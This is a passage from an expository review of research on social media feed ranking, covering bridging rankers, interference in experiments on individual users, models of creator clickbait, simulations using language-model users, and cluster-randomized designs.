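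Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still see a reason for platforms to act on toxic posts, since hate speech can lead to violence against people who never see it online. They suggest putting a warning on toxic posts and letting users decide, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions. If their result holds up, low toxicity is an incomplete target in the sense of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. It omits the company people get from a feed, and a ranker strongly optimized for low toxicity could remove that benefit. That would support the optimization explanation's prediction that harm persists in another form.

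### How strongly the new rankers selected

All of these rankers worked with far fewer posts than a platform does. If scores on the new target follow a bell curve, we can estimate how far above average the selected posts would be:

| Ranking | Posts selected | Candidates | Average advantage on the target (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues' stated-preference feed | 10 | About 18 | 0.7 |
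| Bridging rankers on X, for someone who reads ten posts | 10 | 50 | 1.4 |
| A platform with 500 candidates | 10 | 500 | 2.4 |

The bridging rankers replaced most of the platform's order within each batch. On average, they moved a post by about 30% of the batch's length, compared with 33% for a random shuffle. But someone who read all 50 posts would have seen the same posts as before. On Facebook, the extension had to rank the first ten posts separately to avoid long delays, so a person who read only those ten saw no new posts. Piccardi and colleagues' demotion had a much stronger effect on which posts people saw because it kept nearly all hostile posts out of sight.

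The stated-preference feed used people's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with the actual ratings, as Cunningham and colleagues report, choosing the top 10 posts out of 500 would raise the actual rating by only about 0.5 standard deviations (0.2 × 2.4), less than the stated-preference feed achieved with 18 tweets. The platform would do better than that feed once the correlation passed about 0.3.

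Small pools are a bigger problem when engagement ranking has chosen the posts in them. Suppose 40 of 500 candidate posts are civil ones from the other side that a user would enjoy, but the platform puts only two of them in its top 50. An extension could move only those two to the top, while a platform that ranked all 500 by the new target could fill the first screen with such posts. Three of the Challenge's rankers partly avoided this limit by adding posts from outside the pool. However, they collected those posts from lists of chosen sources, and the platform's engagement ranking still supplied most of the feed.

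The studies may therefore understate both how much a change of metric could achieve and its risks. The Challenge's team had planned to reward posts for nuance but dropped the nuance classifier from both bridging rankers after finding that it mostly responded to comment length. A platform that gave that score a lot of weight would have filled its comment sections with long comments. Other classifiers may have flaws that would matter only if a platform relied heavily on their scores, and the team did not systematically check the language-model scores behind Diverse Approval.

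None of the studies varied how strongly a ranker optimized for the same new objective, so they can't show whether an objective that works when optimized weakly would still work when optimized strongly. Members of the Challenge's team are now building GreenEarth, a set of open-source recommenders for Bluesky and related apps. A recommender inside an app could choose from a much larger pool of posts that a platform's engagement ranking hadn't already filtered. It could also rank them by the same bridging score at several strengths.

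## Effects that experiments on individual users miss

A new ranker might have a larger effect if everyone used it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a few thousand people had altered feeds, while publishers, politicians and most of the participants' friends were still writing for the platforms' own rankers. Stray and colleagues expect that polarization would fall further if a platform adopted their rankers, partly because users influence one another and partly because creators would have new incentives. Their experiment couldn't test this because it changed only individual participants' feeds.

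### Interference between users

Randomized experiments normally assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect *interference*. The assumption is reasonable for a blood-pressure pill but not for social media, where each person's feed consists of what other people write and share.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, give the example of a nationwide American experiment in which Facebook users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The feature directly led to about 60,000 extra votes, and its influence on users' friends led to another 280,000. A study of the direct effect alone would have missed more than four fifths of the total.

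Interference can also hide an effect completely. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 posts are hostile on a platform where everyone has a chronological feed. The platform introduces engagement ranking, and publishers respond by posting 30% more hostile content, so the number rises to 130. Researchers then move a random 1% of users back to a chronological feed.

| Hostile posts per 1,000 | Everyone chronological | Chronological group in the experiment | Ranked group in the experiment | Measured effect | Full effect |
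|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking changes only what publishers write | 100 | 130 | 130 | 0 | 30 |
| Ranking also shows users 20% more of the hostile posts | 100 | 130 | 156 | 26 | 56 |

In the first row, both groups read the same angrier publishers, so the measured difference is zero. In the second row, the measured difference is less than half of the full effect. Both are correct estimates of what happens when one user switches feeds. But the experiment would also show no difference if publishers hadn't changed at all, so a null result is not evidence of hidden harm. Showing such harm requires evidence about how the publishers changed.

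The ranker can also carry effects from one group to the other. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes an experiment in which a platform recommended more newly published content to some users. The control group also began to consume more of it, although its algorithm had not changed, because the system learned from the treated users' responses. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes another route, in which videos that do well with treated users earn higher scores and so rank higher for everyone.

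Running an experiment for longer doesn't solve the problem, because someone who has had a chronological feed for years still reads publishers who write for the ranked feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that interference usually biases estimates toward zero, but accept that it can also inflate them. They still see some use for individual experiments. A trial in which people give up social media for a few weeks is a good guide for someone deciding whether to take a break, since everyone else will stay online during that break too.

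### A model of clickbait and quality

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models how creators respond to a ranker. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much to invest in quality and in "gaming tricks", such as a misleading headline or an offensive phrase. Both increase engagement, but tricks do so at a lower cost. Users like quality and dislike tricks, and they ignore any item that would leave them worse off than doing something else. The platform shows each user the highest-scoring item that the user would accept. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows their item, minus the cost of making it.

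In the paper's main example, *q* is the quality of an item and *g* is the amount of trickery:

**engagement = q + g**

**user's benefit = q − g/t + α**

**creator's cost = q + γg**

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit of an item made without effort, and γ, which is less than 1, is the cost of tricks relative to quality.

A creator who always made the same item would lose to a rival who made a slightly more engaging one. In equilibrium, where no creator could do better by changing strategy, creators therefore vary their effort at random. Under engagement ranking, they add clickbait until users are about to leave. After that, they can add more only if they also improve the item, so the items with the most clickbait also have the highest quality.

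The next table applies the formulas to two creators when tricks are free (γ = 0) and both *t* and α are 1. The figures are averages for the item the user sees.

| Ranking | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this example, engagement ranking produces items as good as those from quality ranking, but the tricks cancel out everything the user would have gained. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if users have the same tolerance for tricks and items made without effort have some value (α > 0), engagement ranking always leaves users worse off than a random choice of such items. If items made without effort have no value, users get zero benefit either way. When users differ in tolerance, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random selection.

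An experiment on individual users would miss this harm. If researchers showed one user randomly chosen items, creators would go on making items for the engagement ranker, and the user's benefit would still be 0. The benefit would rise to 1 only if the platform stopped ranking by engagement for everyone.

Average quality falls as tricks take more effort, because creators have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing a ranking formula, as X has done, could improve quality by making the formula easier to game. But higher quality doesn't always benefit users more. In the table's example, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 lowers average quality from 0.67 to 0.14 but raises the user's benefit from 0 to 0.08.

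In the model, ranking just as strictly by quality removes the harm, which supports the explanation that the harm comes from the metric. But the model assumes that the platform can observe quality perfectly. A real platform would have to rely on a classifier or survey predictions, and creators would look for easy ways to score well on those too.

Immorlica and colleagues also tested the predicted link between tricks and quality on survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. They treated an author's anger as a trick and the number of likes as a sign of quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. This is weak support for the prediction, because likes are a form of engagement and the correlation may mean only that people like angry tweets.

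### Evidence that creators adapt

Ranking can affect how much people post as well as what they post. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models creators who choose how often to post and finds that a platform may have to trade users' satisfaction now against creators' engagement later.

In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues report a trade-off of this kind from a field experiment with a video platform that has hundreds of millions of daily users. For eight days in January 2021, the platform stopped recommending a random 15% of its most popular creators to a tenth of its users. Those users spent 1.34% less time watching videos than a control group but uploaded 2.71% more of their own. Zeng and colleagues suggest that seeing only popular creators discourages people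 from posting. The experiment could detect this effect on posting because it measured each user's own uploads, but it didn't change the ranking objective.

In 2022, Instagram began to promote video over pictures. Bauer and Soulié (2025), in *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news*, studied 23,283 posts by 20 French newspapers and magazines. Engagement with video posts rose by 45% relative to picture posts, and the outlets increased the share of posts with video by an average of 5%. The largest increase came after late July, almost three months after the first announcement. If publishers generally take that long to adapt, a short experiment could miss their response even if it changed everyone's feed.

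The study had no comparison group of outlets unaffected by the change, and the general trend toward short videos could explain part of the shift. Bauer and Soulié reply that engagement with the outlets' videos hadn't been rising before the change.

In a third case, YouTube stopped personalizing recommendations, search and ads for children's videos in January 2020 under a settlement with US regulators. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared creators among 5,066 top American channels and found that, after the change, those who made children's videos produced 18% less content and moved toward videos for other audiences. Losing personalized ads may have mattered more than losing personalized recommendations, since it reduced what a video could earn.

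These studies show that creators respond to what platforms promote and pay for, but none of them measured hostility. The most direct evidence that ranking makes publishers more hostile is what political parties and BuzzFeed told Facebook after the MSI change.

### Platforms with simulated users

A simulation can change the feed for a whole population at once. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a platform with 500 users simulated by a language model, GPT-4o-mini. They gave each user a description based on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could comment on a news story or repost something and follow its author.

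In Larooij and Törnberg's study, half of each ten-post timeline consisted of highly reposted posts from accounts the user didn't follow, so their description of the results as arising without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization isn't quite accurate. The chronological version replaced these posts with the newest ones, which makes it a better test of a platform without engagement ranking. A third version showed posts that a classifier rated as empathetic or well reasoned.

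The table compares the three. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and runs from 0, when all users or posts have equal shares, to 1, when one has everything.

| Outcome | Base platform | Chronological | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows that cross party lines | About 8% | No improvement | About 13% |
| Inequality of followers (Gini) | 0.83 | 0.51 | Slightly above base |
| Inequality of reposts (Gini) | 0.94 | 0.73 | Slightly above base |
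| Followers of the most popular user | 203 | 56 | 168 |
| Link between extreme views and influence | Weak (correlation of about 0.1) | Stronger | Much weaker |

The chronological feed spread attention more evenly because popularity no longer made posts more visible. But users still followed their own side, and those with extreme views gained relatively more influence. Bridging content helped with both problems but slightly increased inequality of attention. Showing people more posts from the other party made little difference because they continued to engage with their own side.

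Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from how networks grow through emotional reposting, which would favor the supply-and-demand explanation. They also warn that language models are opaque and have their own biases, and that simulations are hard to check against real data.

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt the finding on segregation. The researchers used the same simulation framework and kept the platform fixed while they removed partisan statements from the users' descriptions. With full descriptions, almost no users followed anyone from the other party. When the researchers removed each user's party and the lists of people and groups the user loved or hated, the share of follows that crossed party lines approached the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among American legislators on Twitter.

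The simulated users were also too partisan before they had interacted. Their gap on the feeling thermometer was 15 points wider than that of the survey respondents they represented. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey records someone's opinion of a party but not how much they care about it, while a language model treats every statement as an instruction. No version of the descriptions matched all of the real-world figures.

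This criticism weakens the claim that a minimal platform produces echo chambers by itself. It weakens the comparison of feeds less, because Larooij and Törnberg used the same kinds of users in each version. The more even spread of attention also has a simple mechanical cause that doesn't depend on partisanship.

Other simulations give conflicting results on whether recommendations matter. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) compared recommendations with a baseline that had none, where posts reached only the author's connections. Adding recommendations increased both the spread of opinions and their average distance from neutral, by up to 0.12 on scales from 0 to 1. But recommendations also brought each post to more people, so some of the increase could come from greater exposure rather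 than from the algorithm's choice of recipients.

Language models can also err in the opposite direction. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that simulated users often drift toward consensus when the models are trained to be helpful and harmless. Simulation results can be hard to reproduce, too. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) rebuilt another team's echo-chamber simulation and recovered only some of its results.

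*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) provides the most encouraging check. It used 13,835 simulated users to test ways to increase engagement with verified news. Adding news to feeds had effects in the same direction as in a comparable experiment on people, and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. Moving news up the feed worked best in the simulation, but the human experiment didn't test that. The human experiment also couldn't confirm predictions about how a whole network would develop, and simulations would need to get those right to fill the gap left by experiments on individual users.

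### Experiments on whole systems

Researchers can reduce interference by assigning groups of connected people to the same feed. This method, *graph cluster randomization*, divides the network into communities with many ties inside them and few between them. If researchers give a new feed to 1% of users, each chosen independently, someone with 100 friends will on average have one friend who gets it. If that person's whole community gets the feed, most of their friends may have it.

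Randomizing whole communities instead of individuals reduces precision, because people in the same community resemble one another. Suppose an experiment covers 100,000 people in 100 communities of 1,000, and 1% of the variation in attitudes lies between communities. The sample then gives about as much precision as 9,100 independent people would (100,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.01)). The smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect rises from about 0.02 standard deviations to about 0.06, which is larger than most effects on polarization that researchers have found.

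Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that social media companies have long used cluster designs to test product features. Researchers have also run group-level experiments across Reddit communities and across municipalities. But a publisher with a national audience would have little reason to change its posts for a few small communities, so measuring how publishers respond may require experiments on whole countries or language areas. Facebook's separate feed for publishers covered six whole countries in 2017, but the company didn't choose them at random.

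A platform could also randomize creators. It could give replies less weight when it ranks posts by a random half of creators, tell those creators about the change, and see whether they write fewer provocative posts. Hu, Huang and Zhang used two large randomized experiments on a short-video platform to study the value of sending viewers to small creators (*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*), so experiments on how platforms distribute attention are feasible.

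These designs also suffer from interference, which can make effects look too large. Suppose two groups of creators each get 50 views, and a platform boosts one group. That group rises to 70 views and the other falls to 30, a difference of 40. If the platform boosted everyone, each group would still get 50 views, so the true effect on views would be zero. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) shows that simple comparisons in creator experiments can be badly biased for this reason, and proposes a correction that models how items compete for places in the feed.

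Platforms could learn a lot from ordinary launches if they introduced new rankings country by country, in random order. Researchers could compare countries that already had the change with those that didn't yet, and publishers would have time to adapt. A public log of dates, countries and weights would let outsiders do the same analysis. It would also help them separate the effects of changes made close together, such as several of Facebook's in early 2018. X's public code shows when some weights change, but if a new weight applies to everyone at once, there is no comparison group.

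Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, if they need it to study systemic risks such as harm to elections or public health. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 include the results of companies' own randomized tests as an example of data that researchers can request. A researcher could therefore ask for the results of a past cluster experiment, but couldn't use the article to make a platform run a new one.

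By late 2026, the main published experiments on feed ranking (at Meta, X and ShareChat, and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge) had all randomly assigned users individually. Evidence about effects on whole systems came from launches without random assignment, experiments on other questions, and simulations.
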